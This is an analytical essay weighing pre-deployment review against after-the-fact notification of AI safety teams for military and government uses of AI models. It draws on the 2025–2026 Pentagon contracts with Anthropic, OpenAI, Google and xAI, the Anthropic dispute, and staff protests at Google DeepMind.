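# Should AI Safety Teams Review Military and Government Uses Before Deployment, or Be Informed Afterwards?

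## How governments buy AI models, and when a safety team can act

Companies that develop large AI models sell them to armed forces, intelligence agencies and police as well as to businesses and the public. The same model that drafts a supply officer's emails can also summarise intelligence reports or help to plan a strike. Most large developers employ a safety team to study and limit the harm that their models can do. The team can include alignment researchers, who try to make models behave as people intend; misuse specialists, who look for damage that customers could do with them; and responsible-AI reviewers, who assess particular products and sales. People disagree about how much say the team should have over government sales. A company could require the team's agreement before a military use begins, ask for its advice, or tell it once the work is under way.

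Most of the public evidence concerns the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which the government has called the Department of War since September 2025. In July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Within eight months the Pentagon had cut off Anthropic for refusing to drop two limits on use. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* follows the dispute through the courts.

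### One sale, stage by stage

A sale usually starts with the government describing a problem and companies bidding to solve it. A safety team that sees its company's proposal can learn who the customer is and what the customer wants, and can still change any part of the plan, including whether to bid. In January 2026, two Pentagon units opened a $100 million contest for software that directs drone swarms on a commander's orders. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) reports that one successful entry, led by the software firm Applied Intuition, planned to use OpenAI's model to translate voice commands into machine-readable instructions. OpenAI limited its role to that translation and stayed out of drone control, weapon integration and target selection, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Such limits are easy to set at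 this stage because no soldier depends on the product yet. But translation is only a step away from drone control, since the instructions go to the swarm, and Applied Intuition is better placed than OpenAI to see what happens to them.

A safety team can next act when the contract is drafted. By reading the draft, it can learn the permitted purposes, the length of the deal and what information the company will get back. It can still press for red lines (uses the company will not permit under any contract), a right to suspend service, or a rule that the customer must seek new permission in certain cases. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), for example, intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency need a new agreement before they can use the company's services. The government may want fewer limits. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit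 Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing a later court opinion, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department in January 2026 to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. That wording lets the government use a model for any legal purpose, even one the company's own policy prohibits.

A reviewer could examine the terms of the July 2025 contracts, but the contracts described hardly any uses. Each had a ceiling of $200 million and covered work "across a variety of mission areas", in CDAO's words. Albon (2025) noted at the time, in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, that the Pentagon did not specify the missions. HigherGov, a database of public contracts, lists OpenAI's contract as a two-year prototype agreement with a potential value of just under $2 million, about a hundredth of the announced ceiling. Its entry for Anthropic is nearly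 identical. Whatever explains the gap, the parties had yet to define most of the work.

*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, that were released through a lawsuit. All four agreements contain an "information sharing" provision for a two-way exchange of data and expertise between the company and the military. The companies also agreed to run "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" so that the Pentagon could anticipate dangers from coming models, according to the extract in AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon Contracts Reveal*. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. The provisions could help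 a safety team because a developer's staff might hear what the military does with a model. But a duty to share information does not require the military to wait for the company's answer, and what the engineers on the contract hear may never reach their safety colleagues.

Engineers then put the model on a network, and the choice of network determines much of what the developer can see later. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal handles data up to Impact Level 5, the top level for sensitive but unclassified information, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026). The agreements that the Pentagon announced in May 2026 cover Levels 6 and 7, which are classified, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Inks AI Deal With Major Tech Firms*. Some classified work runs on air-gapped networks, which are cut off from outside connections, so the developer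 cannot monitor, update or switch off its model there. During set-up, a safety team can learn where the model will run and which usage records the company will receive. It can also still adjust the safety stack, the software around a model that detects or refuses prohibited uses, such as classifiers, filters and monitoring.

At this stage, there may be an integrator between the developer and the customer, meaning a contractor that builds another company's model into a system for the government. *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) explains that Anthropic's model reached the Pentagon through the integrator Palantir, which already had approval for classified operations, and at the same time through the $200 million pilot. A team that examined only the pilot would have missed the route through Palantir.

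Once the customer's staff start using the model, a safety team can learn about their uses only from logs, customer reports or the press. If the company still controls the system, the team can tighten filters or ask managers to suspend service. By May 2026, more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel had used GenAI.mil, and DefenseScoop reported that they had entered tens of millions of prompts in five months. Nobody can approve that many prompts one at a time, so any check before use has to cover categories of use.

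Safety teams have the most difficulty keeping track of new uses under an existing contract. Project Maven began in 2017 as a pilot in which Google, Palantir and others developed software to pick out people and objects in drone and satellite footage. It has since become a permanent programme. Toh and Ayoub list phone locations, social media and radar among its newer data sources, and report that the Army uses the system that grew out of Maven to help choose targets. A programme can expand like this without going through the supplier's reviewers unless the contract requires the customer to come back and ask.

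When an expansion does need a formal amendment, the company gets another chance to review it. For *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) obtained a 2026 amendment to OpenAI's prototype contract that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon deny agreeing to this. OpenAI says the document was an early draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the text was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. If OpenAI's account is right, the company changed a use after signing the original contract and before the new terms took effect.

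A safety team has the most information at renewal, when it can compare the uses it expected with those it has heard about. It can then ask for new terms or recommend leaving. OpenAI's prototype agreement reached this point in 2026, when its end date moved from June of that year to June 2027. By renewal, however, the customer may have built its work around the model. According to Bot Mutiny, the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products out of its systems within 180 days in March 2026. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials were still moving classified work to other suppliers in September and expected to finish by October. A customer that wanted to keep the model would hardly move faster than the Pentagon, which wanted to leave.

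### Review, notification and the power to block

A pre-deployment review is an examination of a proposed use that must finish before the customer can begin that use. After-the-fact notification means telling the safety team about a use once the company has signed the contract or the customer has begun the use. Suppose a company signs a contract in March and tells its safety team in April, and the customer is due to start in June. The April message is after-the-fact notification, even though nobody has used the model yet, because the company has already committed itself. If the contract bars the customer from starting until the team has examined the use, that examination is a pre-deployment review even though it comes after signing, because the customer has to wait for it.

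Between those two arrangements lie several degrees of involvement, and companies that say they "involve" their safety staff may mean any of them:

1. Told afterwards: the team hears of a use that the company has already promised or the customer has already begun.

2. Told beforehand: the team gets the facts before the start and can prepare monitoring, but nobody has to ask for its opinion.

3. Consulted: managers must ask for the team's opinion and hear it, and may then do as they like.

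4. Required to agree: the use cannot begin without the team's consent.

A safety team can block a use before it starts only if the company requires the team's agreement. The use then cannot go ahead unless a named senior manager overrules the team's objection, which is called an override. A company can allow overrides and still give the team a real power to block, as long as a particular person has to make the decision and answer for it. If a sales director can simply note the objection and sign, the team has only been consulted.

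How early a safety team reviews a government use and how much power it has over that use vary separately, so a company that changes one has not necessarily changed the other. A team without the power to block a contract may study a proposal for two months before the bid and write a highly critical memo, and the company may sign anyway. Another team may learn from a newspaper that a police force has been using its model to analyze faces, and cut off the service that afternoon because its rules allow it to suspend any account. Acting late can still be disruptive, as the months of work on replacing Anthropic illustrate, and the harm may already have happened.

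### What the approval is for

"Approval" can refer to four different decisions. Approving a model, in a model release review, means judging it safe enough to release, whoever the customer is. Approving a contract means accepting a customer and a set of terms. Approving a category of use means accepting a kind of work, such as translating documents or ranking targets. Approving an operation would require company staff to judge a particular raid or strike.

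Most of the safety rules that AI companies have published concern the model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to what a model is capable of, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Those tests give the same result whether the buyer is a hospital or an air force. The argument over military sales is about the other decisions, largely the contract and the category of use. A contract can be too vague to judge, as those of July 2025 were. A single operation is specific, but it is secret, often urgent, and the responsibility of commanders. Categories are specific enough to assess and few enough to keep up with, so they are the natural unit for a review, though the review depends on someone describing the use accurately.

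A developer might sell an army a translation service for reading foreign equipment manuals, a use that the safety team reviews and clears before the work starts. A year later, the army starts feeding intercepted phone messages into the same service. The use, meaning what this customer does with the model, is new, but the model has not changed, so no model release review takes place. If the contract says "translation", the army may not need to amend it either. Errors are now more dangerous, because a mistranslated message could put the wrong man on a target list, whereas a mistranslated manual wastes a mechanic's afternoon. If the army has intercepted its own citizens' messages, the service has also become part of domestic surveillance.

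The safety team properly reviewed the use of the model to translate manuals before deployment, but that review did not cover the interceptions. If the company told critics that its safety team had cleared the contract in advance, that would be true only of the manuals. If managers told the team about the new use afterwards, it might find out from a quarterly report nine months in, and could then at most seek a suspension. With a few weeks' warning, it could set up checks on translation quality. If managers had to consult it, it could recommend that a human linguist confirm any passage that bears on targeting, but they could decline. If they needed its agreement, the army would have to wait for the team's answer, or for a named executive to override it.

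All of this assumes the army tells the company about the messages, but it might regard the interception programme itself as secret. It also depends on how the company defines its categories. If they are defined by task, the work is filed under "translation", as OpenAI's part in the drone contest could be, and never gets a second look. To trigger one, the categories have to be defined by the source of the material and the purpose of the work.

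### Timeline, July 2025 to December 2026

- 14 July 2025: CDAO announces contracts of up to $200 million each for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.
- January 2026: Hegseth orders "any lawful use" terms.
- 27 February: Hegseth orders Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk.
- 28 February: OpenAI announces its Pentagon agreement.
- 1 May: The Pentagon announces classified-network agreements with eight companies, without Anthropic.
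- Late August: A California judge rules that the Pentagon punished Anthropic illegally.
- 25 September: A Washington appeals court upholds a parallel designation, 2–1, as Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports.
- 13 October: Anthropic seeks a rehearing.
- Into December: The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely.

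## The case for review before deployment

Supporters of pre-deployment review want a company's safety team to examine a dangerous government use while the customer still has to wait for the answer. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some government uses of AI do harm that nobody can undo.

2. The developer knows of failures in its model that the customer may not know about.

3. The company has the most bargaining power before it signs.

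4. Remedies for a breach of contract come too late to prevent the harm.

If all four are true, a safety team that hears about a use only after deployment has missed the best chance to prevent the worst outcomes.

### Irreversible harm

Review after deployment cannot undo some of the harm that military and government uses can cause. Nobody can reverse a strike on the wrong house the way a clerk can correct an invoice. Surveillance can be irreversible too, because an agency that deletes its file on a protester still cannot undo an arrest or make the officers who read the file forget it.

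More than 600 Google employees appealed to this premise in April 2026, when they asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work. "Human lives are already being lost", they wrote, according to the TechRadar article of that title. Armed forces already use language models in work close to decisions about whom to kill. Jessica Tillipman's *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic's model Claude was generating proposed targets in the American campaign against Iran.

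Delay can also lead to deaths. A model that spots incoming missiles sooner protects no one until it is deployed, and Hegseth's January 2026 strategy memo ranked the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of imperfect alignment. Supporters of review can reply that the premise covers only uses that could do irreversible harm, so most office work could start at once. Reviews of other uses need not take long. The July 2025 prototype contracts ran for two years, and a two-week review would have taken about 2% of that time. Two weeks is far too long during a battle, which is a reason to review categories of use in advance.

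### What the developer knows

A developer tests its model before release, sees how it fails for many customers and knows what changed between versions. An intelligence unit that knows a region far better than the developer may still not know that the model mistranslates a local dialect, or that it answers confidently when a photograph is too blurred to support any answer.

The Google signatories made only a modest claim of this kind, writing that as people who work on AI, they know that these systems "do make mistakes". This doesn't show that they know of failures the Pentagon has missed. But the Pentagon does seem to accept that developers have relevant technical expertise. According to Tillipman, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that officials would listen to the company's technical expertise but did not want its opinion on whether a military action was a good idea.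 A safety team's knowledge of the model gives it standing to say that the model is too unreliable to rank targets, but no special standing to say which war is just.

However, reviewers can only assess how a customer plans to use a system before it is deployed. The customer may promise that an officer will check every target, and the reviewers may never learn that on a busy night the officer has 20 seconds for each. Google workers told TIME in 2024 that the company had limited insight into how government customers used its infrastructure. They thought it might be impossible to tell whether a customer was breaking Google's acceptable use policy.

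But when the company cannot monitor how its model is used, notifying the safety team later has the same weakness. The team would still depend on the customer's description, and would get it after the work had begun. Reviewers who see the plan first can at least ask how many targets each officer will have to check in an hour, and test whether people catch the model's errors at that speed. The Google signatories argued that Google should refuse all classified work because harmful uses on air-gapped networks could occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them", The Next Web reported. Limited visibility is a good reason to distrust an approval, and may be a good reason to refuse some uses, but it is a poor reason to delay the safety team's involvement until after deployment.

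### Bargaining power before signing

A company can walk away without breaking any promise before it signs a contract, but afterwards it usually needs the government's consent to change the terms. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) argues that the most important decisions about military AI are now made in contract negotiations, because the international agreements on it are not binding.

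Two 2026 deals suggest that companies have some room to negotiate. Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). If both accounts are right, two companies selling similar products to the same buyer within about two months got different terms on controls that a safety team would want to keep. Now that Google has agreed to its terms, a reviewer there who objects has to persuade the Pentagon as well as Google.

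OpenAI's deal is also the best evidence against the premise. The company announced the agreement on 28 February, after a few days of negotiation, and stricter wording on domestic surveillance by 2 March. Tillipman attributes the change to a public backlash that included a user boycott and an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees. A company can evidently win better terms after signing, but OpenAI did so within days, while the whole industry was watching. A safety team cannot count on a boycott two years into a contract, especially over a classified use the public does not know about.

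A company's bargaining power may also be small at every stage. Anthropic insisted on its two limits and lost the Pentagon's business. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted terms similar to Google's. Altman told his staff he expected at least one rival, which he assumed would be xAI, to promise the government whatever it wanted. A buyer with that many suppliers does not have to concede much to any of them. Early review is still useful because it lets a company decline the riskiest part of a job, as OpenAI did when it limited its role in the drone contest to translation.

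Uses also change after approval, as in the earlier example of an army that moves from translating manuals to translating intercepted messages. No review can foresee every change, but if the company can get it into the contract, it can require the customer to come back before making certain changes. OpenAI, for example, requires a new agreement before the National Security Agency can use its services. This should work fairly well because a new agency is easy to recognise. A new purpose inside the same agency is much harder to recognise, and the customer usually decides whether it counts as new.

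### Remedies that come too late

If the government breaks a limit on use in an ordinary federal contract, the supplier typically has to keep working while it pursues a claim under the Contract Disputes Act, according to Tillipman, an associate dean at George Washington University. The process ends months or years after the contested use, and a supplier that wins usually receives money.

Press reports suggest that the Pentagon has made many of its AI deals as "other transaction" agreements, which are not subject to the main federal purchasing rules or the Contract Disputes Act. Under these agreements, a company has only the dispute procedure, termination rights and remedies that it negotiated. If its model reaches the military through an integrator, those rights may be in a separate contract with the integrator. A safety team that wants the right to pause a service during a dispute therefore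 has to get somebody to ask for it before the contract is signed.

OpenAI's amended terms provide that its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. Suppose analysts run the model over a foreign data set and it incidentally produces profiles of several hundred Americans. OpenAI might call that surveillance, while the Pentagon could answer that nobody intended it. Tillipman points out that the government is the first interpreter of such terms, and often the only one at the moment of use. The analysts could therefore continue while the lawyers argued. If OpenAI won two years later, it might collect damages, although its own losses are hard to identify. The people profiled are not parties to the contract and would get nothing from it.

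Cancelling the contract would not help them either. By then the conduct has already happened, and termination also ends the product's harmless uses. A company may not be able to withdraw at all. The Washington Post reported that military commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. Chatham House notes that the break with Anthropic reportedly came too late to keep the company's models out of strikes on Iran that weekend. The strikes are evidence of how slowly a break takes effect, but not of a breach, because Anthropic's two limits concerned mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and proposing targets for people to approve crosses neither.

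Penalties imposed after a breach can still deter one, and most business contracts rely on them because neither side wants to pay damages or lose a partner. But the threat of losing a supplier probably does not restrain the Pentagon much, since it went through months of disruption to replace Anthropic rather than accept two limits on use.

Prior review has a related weakness, because a customer that would break a contract would also depart from the plan it showed the reviewers. A review protects against bad faith only if it leads to controls that work without the customer's cooperation. For example, the company might insist on running the model in its own cloud, where filters can block a request immediately. Tillipman thinks OpenAI's safety stack may be the most meaningful protection in its agreement for this reason. She also warns that nobody has settled which provision takes precedence if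 the stack blocks something that "any lawful use" allows. In his memo, Hegseth tells the department to use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military work.

Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to settle questions of surveillance and lethal targeting, because contracts bind only their parties, who can rewrite them. She does not conclude that companies should review more, and one can accept her account of remedies and still think a corporate safety team is the wrong body to fill the gap. But for a company that has to decide on a contract before Congress acts, her analysis is a strong reason not to rely on fixing problems later.

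### Who asks for review, and what they ask for

Much of the pressure for a say before deployment has come from staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Some of them want a ban. TIME reported that nearly 200 signed a letter in May 2024 calling for a new governance body to prevent military clients from using DeepMind's technology. The April 2026 letter called on Google to refuse classified work. Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026), relying on the news site Decrypt, adds that the signatories also wanted a standing ethics board that included employees to evaluate proposed military deals. Of these demands, the board would come closest to a pre-deployment review, because it would evaluate deals before Google signed them.

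In May 2026, organisers at DeepMind's London office asked Google to recognise two trade unions, Unite and the Communication Workers Union (CWU). The CWU's members at DeepMind had voted by 98% to seek recognition, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The staff wanted "the creation of an independent ethics oversight body" and an "individual right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds", as quoted in Morningstar's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use*. Fortune (2026) reported that they also asked Google to restore its former commitment not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

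The published demands leave open who would appoint the ethics body, whether it would see a contract before or after signing, and whether it could block one. It could therefore be anything from a committee that reads annual reports to one whose consent Google needs. If employees had the right to refuse, Google could still sign any contract, but it would have to find people willing to do the work. That could matter in an office whose researchers are hard to replace, as *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) describes them.

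Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public mediation service. A DeepMind spokesperson described the request as one to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). On 1 December, Steinhorn reported that about 1,200 London staff would vote soon. The employees say DeepMind argues that they have no right to bargain over which contracts and technologies they work on. If that view prevails, the union could win the vote and still be unable to make Google negotiate about an ethics body.

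IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International also condemned Google's decision in February 2025 to drop its pledge on weapons and surveillance. They were protesting the loss of a ban, so a review that cleared weapons work would hardly satisfy them.

Those who demand independent review fear that reviewers will otherwise approve whatever management wants. DeepMind's leaders once hoped that an independent ethics board would govern the uses of their technology, but according to TIME, the board met only once. A DeepMind employee writing in ZNetwork's *AI Workers Against the War Machine* says that Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance without input from the lab's safety and responsibility team. A review that defers to management can be worse than none, because the company can then tell critics that its experts cleared the contract.

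Supporters can reply that compliant reviewers would be just as quiet if they heard about a use afterwards, so the risk of compliance is no reason to prefer notification. Companies can also make reviewers harder to ignore. For example, the former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner proposes in *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* that staff receive a yearly count of the findings that leaders overrode. This would embarrass managers but would not prevent them from overriding reviewers.

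### If one premise fails

If all four premises hold, the safety team should review potentially irreversible uses before they begin and read the contract before the company signs it. The argument does not extend to supply forms and routine email. It also does not show that the team needs a veto, since a team that managers only have to consult can also raise objections in time. Supporters of a veto must also argue that managers who want the sale will too often ignore good advice, which the history of DeepMind's ethics board makes plausible.

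The argument depends most on the premise that some harm is irreversible. If a company or its customer could repair all the damage, a review beforehand would mostly cause delay, and a prompt report afterwards would be enough. The argument depends less on the other premises. If developers have no special knowledge of how their models fail, somebody should still check a dangerous use first, but the Pentagon's own testers could do it. If the company keeps its bargaining power after signing, the review can wait until shortly before the use begins, as long as the contract makes the customer wait for it. If the company never has bargaining power, the safety team can still advise it to turn the work down.

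Even if remedies were faster, notification would not be enough for every use. If an arbitrator could halt a contested use within a day, notification might be enough for a surveillance programme due to run for a year, because nearly all of the harm would still lie ahead. It would not be enough for an air strike, because the harm would already be done.

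## The case for informing the safety team afterwards

Hardly anyone argues in public that an AI company should tell its safety team about military uses only after they have begun. Pentagon officials mostly object to any company limits, no matter when they are set. Companies describe what their safety staff do but don't always say whether a deployment has to wait for them. But officials and executives have given four reasons that could support informing the team afterwards: some work is too urgent to wait for a committee, a general-purpose model has too many uses to approve one by one, people learn more from experience than from forecasts, and safety researchers are not experts on war.

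### Urgency and the number of uses

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argues from urgency, citing a scenario in which the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. People close to the administration told Albergotti (2026) that when Michael put a similar scenario to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with the company during the attack (*Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*). Anthropic calls this account "patently false" and says every contract it proposed allowed missile defence.

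Whichever account of the conversation is right, the scenario is a poor argument against reviewing missile defence before deployment. Engineers take years to build a missile shield, and a safety team could examine the model's role at any point in that time. The scenario only rules out asking the company to approve each interception.

The pace of routine updates is a better argument. In the Department of War's (2026) January strategy memo, Hegseth ordered officials to get the latest models to the military within 30 days of public release. Suppose a developer has 40 approved military uses and releases a new version of its model. It would have a month to decide whether the new version is safe in all 40. It could sensibly update most of them at once, tell the safety team which ones it had updated, and keep advance checks for the few in which an error could kill someone. Informing the team afterwards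 also makes sense in emergencies. If an embassy has to evacuate on a Sunday and wants a model to sort thousands of messages from stranded citizens, the team can review that use on Monday.

But Hegseth is also trying to speed up the government's own checks. His memo creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute, and in remarks published by Air University he included testing and evaluation among the areas where he was "blowing up" barriers. A company that skips its own review therefore has less reason to assume the Pentagon has done a thorough one.

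Michael's second argument, which he made to Anthropic, is that he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) reported that 1.5 million Pentagon workers were using GenAI.mil by June 2026. The goal in Hegseth's memo is to give all three million personnel access to models. A safety team can review categories of use instead of single prompts, but only after someone has thought of those categories.

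The contract's default determines what happens to a use that nobody anticipated. Michael describes three months of talks in which he would name a scenario, such as an attack by a drone swarm, and Anthropic would grant an exception to its restrictions. Under that approach, a restricted use stays forbidden until the company agrees to an exception. If the contract instead forbids a few uses and permits everything else, an unforeseen use can start immediately, and the safety team will hear of it afterwards or not at all. A company probably could not sell a general-purpose model to an army without permitting many uses by default, so even a company that reviews the dangerous categories in advance needs some form of later notice for the rest.

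### Experience and expertise

OpenAI makes the fullest argument for learning from use, although it concerns model releases in general, not military work. *How we think about safety and alignment* says deployment "aids rather than opposes safety" because developers learn from the current system how to make the next one safe. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls this strategy, known as iterative deployment, one of the most important things the company has figured out. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) offers some evidence for it, reporting that limited internal use of a new model exposed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed, and that the company paused access while it improved its safeguards.

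OpenAI could learn from those failures because its staff saw them and could pause the model themselves. On a secret network, they might not be able to do either. The failures may also harm different people. When a model misbehaves inside the company, employees lose some work, but when it misidentifies a house, it can harm the family inside, who won't benefit from the improved version.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that the company's account of its approach biased it towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Such evidence would be even harder to get from a classified programme. OpenAI writes in the same document that the best time to act is "before risks fully materialize", and it tests models both before and after deployment. Its reasoning supports telling the safety team how a use turned out,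 but not skipping the review beforehand.

OpenAI's Pentagon agreement allows this kind of learning. The company promises that safety and alignment researchers with security clearances will be "in the loop" and will "help improve systems over time". Its published terms do not require the military to wait for their approval.

Executives and officials largely agree about the limits of a developer's expertise. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) writes that operational decisions are the military's job and that private companies should not be involved in them. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the department would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", Newsday reported.

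This is a good reason to keep certain questions away from a safety team, but it has little bearing on when the team should be involved. A researcher who cannot judge whether a strike is necessary before deployment will be no better at judging it afterwards. A developer can also still judge its model's reliability in advance. Amodei (2026) does so in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, where he says that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

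Later notice suits a safety team's expertise better in one respect. A reviewer has to know a good deal about command posts to predict how a model will go wrong in one, but mainly needs to know about models to interpret a report that it misread 30 of 1,000 vehicle photographs.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways the US Congress can supervise government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for trouble itself by reading documents, commissioning studies, sending observers and holding hearings (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes). In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up a system that enables citizens and interest groups to monitor the agencies for it. Patrols take a lot of resources, and much of the effort goes into places where nothing is wrong. A legislature that waits for alarms can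 be using its time sensibly even if it looks idle.

A safety team of 20 people cannot watch 1.5 million users, but it could spend its week on three uses that somebody has complained about. It could also read a random sample of usage logs after deployment, if the customer provides them. Sampling takes more work than waiting for complaints, but it can catch harms that nobody has reported.

Reporting harm afterwards works only if someone notices the harm, knows whom to tell and is willing to tell them. The safety team must also be able to trust the report. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a divide between scholars who assume that expert officials will systematically mislead legislators and others who assume that oversight is sufficient. A safety team shouldn't assume that the people who report to it will mislead it, or that their reports will be enough. An integrator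 that wants to renew its contract, for example, has a reason to keep quiet about bad results.

According to the Federalist Society's summary, Congress hears from whistleblowers, interest groups and constituents. Interest groups and constituents know nothing about a secret programme. A man on a target list is unlikely to learn that a language model helped to put him there. An officer who uses the model may see its mistakes, but describing them to a researcher without clearance may be illegal. Inspectors general, the agencies' internal auditors, can investigate, but they do not work for the developer. The developer's own cleared engineers are probably best placed to report problems, because they know the model and may see it in use. But they need a colleague on the safety team whom they are allowed to tell.

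Anthropic's experience in January 2026 shows how badly an informal system can work. After American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, President Trump said that the lights of Caracas had gone off "due to a certain expertise that we have". AEI observes that remarks like this gave Anthropic's staff good reason to ask whether their technology had played a part. An employee did ask Palantir. According to Albergotti, a senior executive there took the question as disapproval and alerted the Pentagon. Anthropic denies having expressed concern and has described the inquiry as routine.

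Ma (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* that Michael told a podcast the episode made him worry about what would happen if "some refusal happened for the next fight". He raised this with Hegseth, and the Pentagon's leaders realised how much they depended on one supplier. A single question after the event contributed to the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon. If the contract had entitled Anthropic to regular reports of use, nobody there would have needed to ask, and Palantir would have had less reason to perceive a threat.

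### What a useful notice contains

Take again the army that buys a service for translating equipment manuals and then feeds intercepted phone messages into it. The company's contract manager could send the safety team either of these notices:

- "The customer continues to use language services within the scope of the contract."
- "Since 3 March, an intelligence unit has used the service to translate about 4,000 intercepted phone messages a week. A linguist checks one in 20. Analysts use the translations to nominate targets."

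Both could be true, but a researcher would learn only from the second that the use has changed and that 95% of the messages go unchecked.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a list of disclosures that a company could adapt. The list is for models that AI developers use in their own research, but many of the questions also apply to an army's use of a model. They ask what tasks the model does, how long it works without human steering, what safeguards are in place, how the developer has tested them, and who has access. A military notice should add the source of the material, the purpose of the work and any known errors. To protect sensitive details, they suggest giving the public high-level summaries and trusted outsiders fuller information. An AI company could similarly give the whole safety team a summary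 and its cleared members the full notice.

The notice has to go to named people on the safety team who hold the necessary clearance and do not report to the sales department. It also has to arrive quickly. If the army translates 4,000 messages a week and the company notifies the team once a quarter, the team may not hear of the new use until 52,000 messages have been translated. With a three-day deadline, it would hear after about 1,700.

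Finally, the recipients need the power to act on a notice. At a minimum, they should be able to ask questions and get answers by a fixed date, and then either suspend the use or take it to a named executive who has to decide. They should be able to suspend the translation of intercepted messages without also suspending the translation of manuals. OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement if the government broke the terms, but that would help little here, because translating the messages may be lawful and within the contract. If the recipients can't suspend or escalate a use, a notice may be useful when the contract comes up for renewal, but it won't change what the army does in the meantime.

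A notice that can trigger a suspension is also the kind the Pentagon has most reason to dislike. Michael says he needs a partner "who's not going to wig out in the middle", and a supplier that reviews a use after it has begun and then stops it could do that. He might well prefer an early refusal, which would give him time to find another supplier. The contract could reduce the problem by delaying any suspension for 14 days, but that would allow another 8,000 messages.

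### Harm, dependence and protest

The obvious objection to informing the safety team afterwards is that the harm will already have happened. Supporters would do better to concede that any use that could kill people the first time needs review before deployment. For uses like translation or sorting images, they can answer that the military repeats most uses, so a warning after the first week can protect people in the second.

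A second objection is that the customer may already depend on the model by the time the team objects. The Next Web (2026) reported that Michael acknowledged Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" in the Pentagon, which in September 2026 still had about a tenth of its classified AI work left to move. In late October, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) still described it as unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. Dependence also affects the supplier's choices. During the dispute, Amodei promised to keep providing Anthropic's models at nominal cost for as long as the transition required, so that troops would not lose important tools during major combat operations. If Anthropic would not withdraw its model then, a safety team at another company could hardly expect its managers to do so over a disputed use.

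Prompt notice makes a suspension easier, because a unit that has used a service for three days can give it up more easily than one that has used it for a year. Having several suppliers also helps. Michael wants all the leading models on the same terms because he needs "redundancy", and Hegseth's memo calls for systems whose parts the military can replace quickly. If another model can take over within hours, a suspension puts fewer soldiers at risk, but it also does less to stop the use, since the military can carry on with a rival's model.

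The third objection is that staff who learn late can only protest or resign. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, resigned a week after the company announced its Pentagon agreement. She wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisution were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". Her resignation made her concerns public, but too late for the company to deliberate further before signing.

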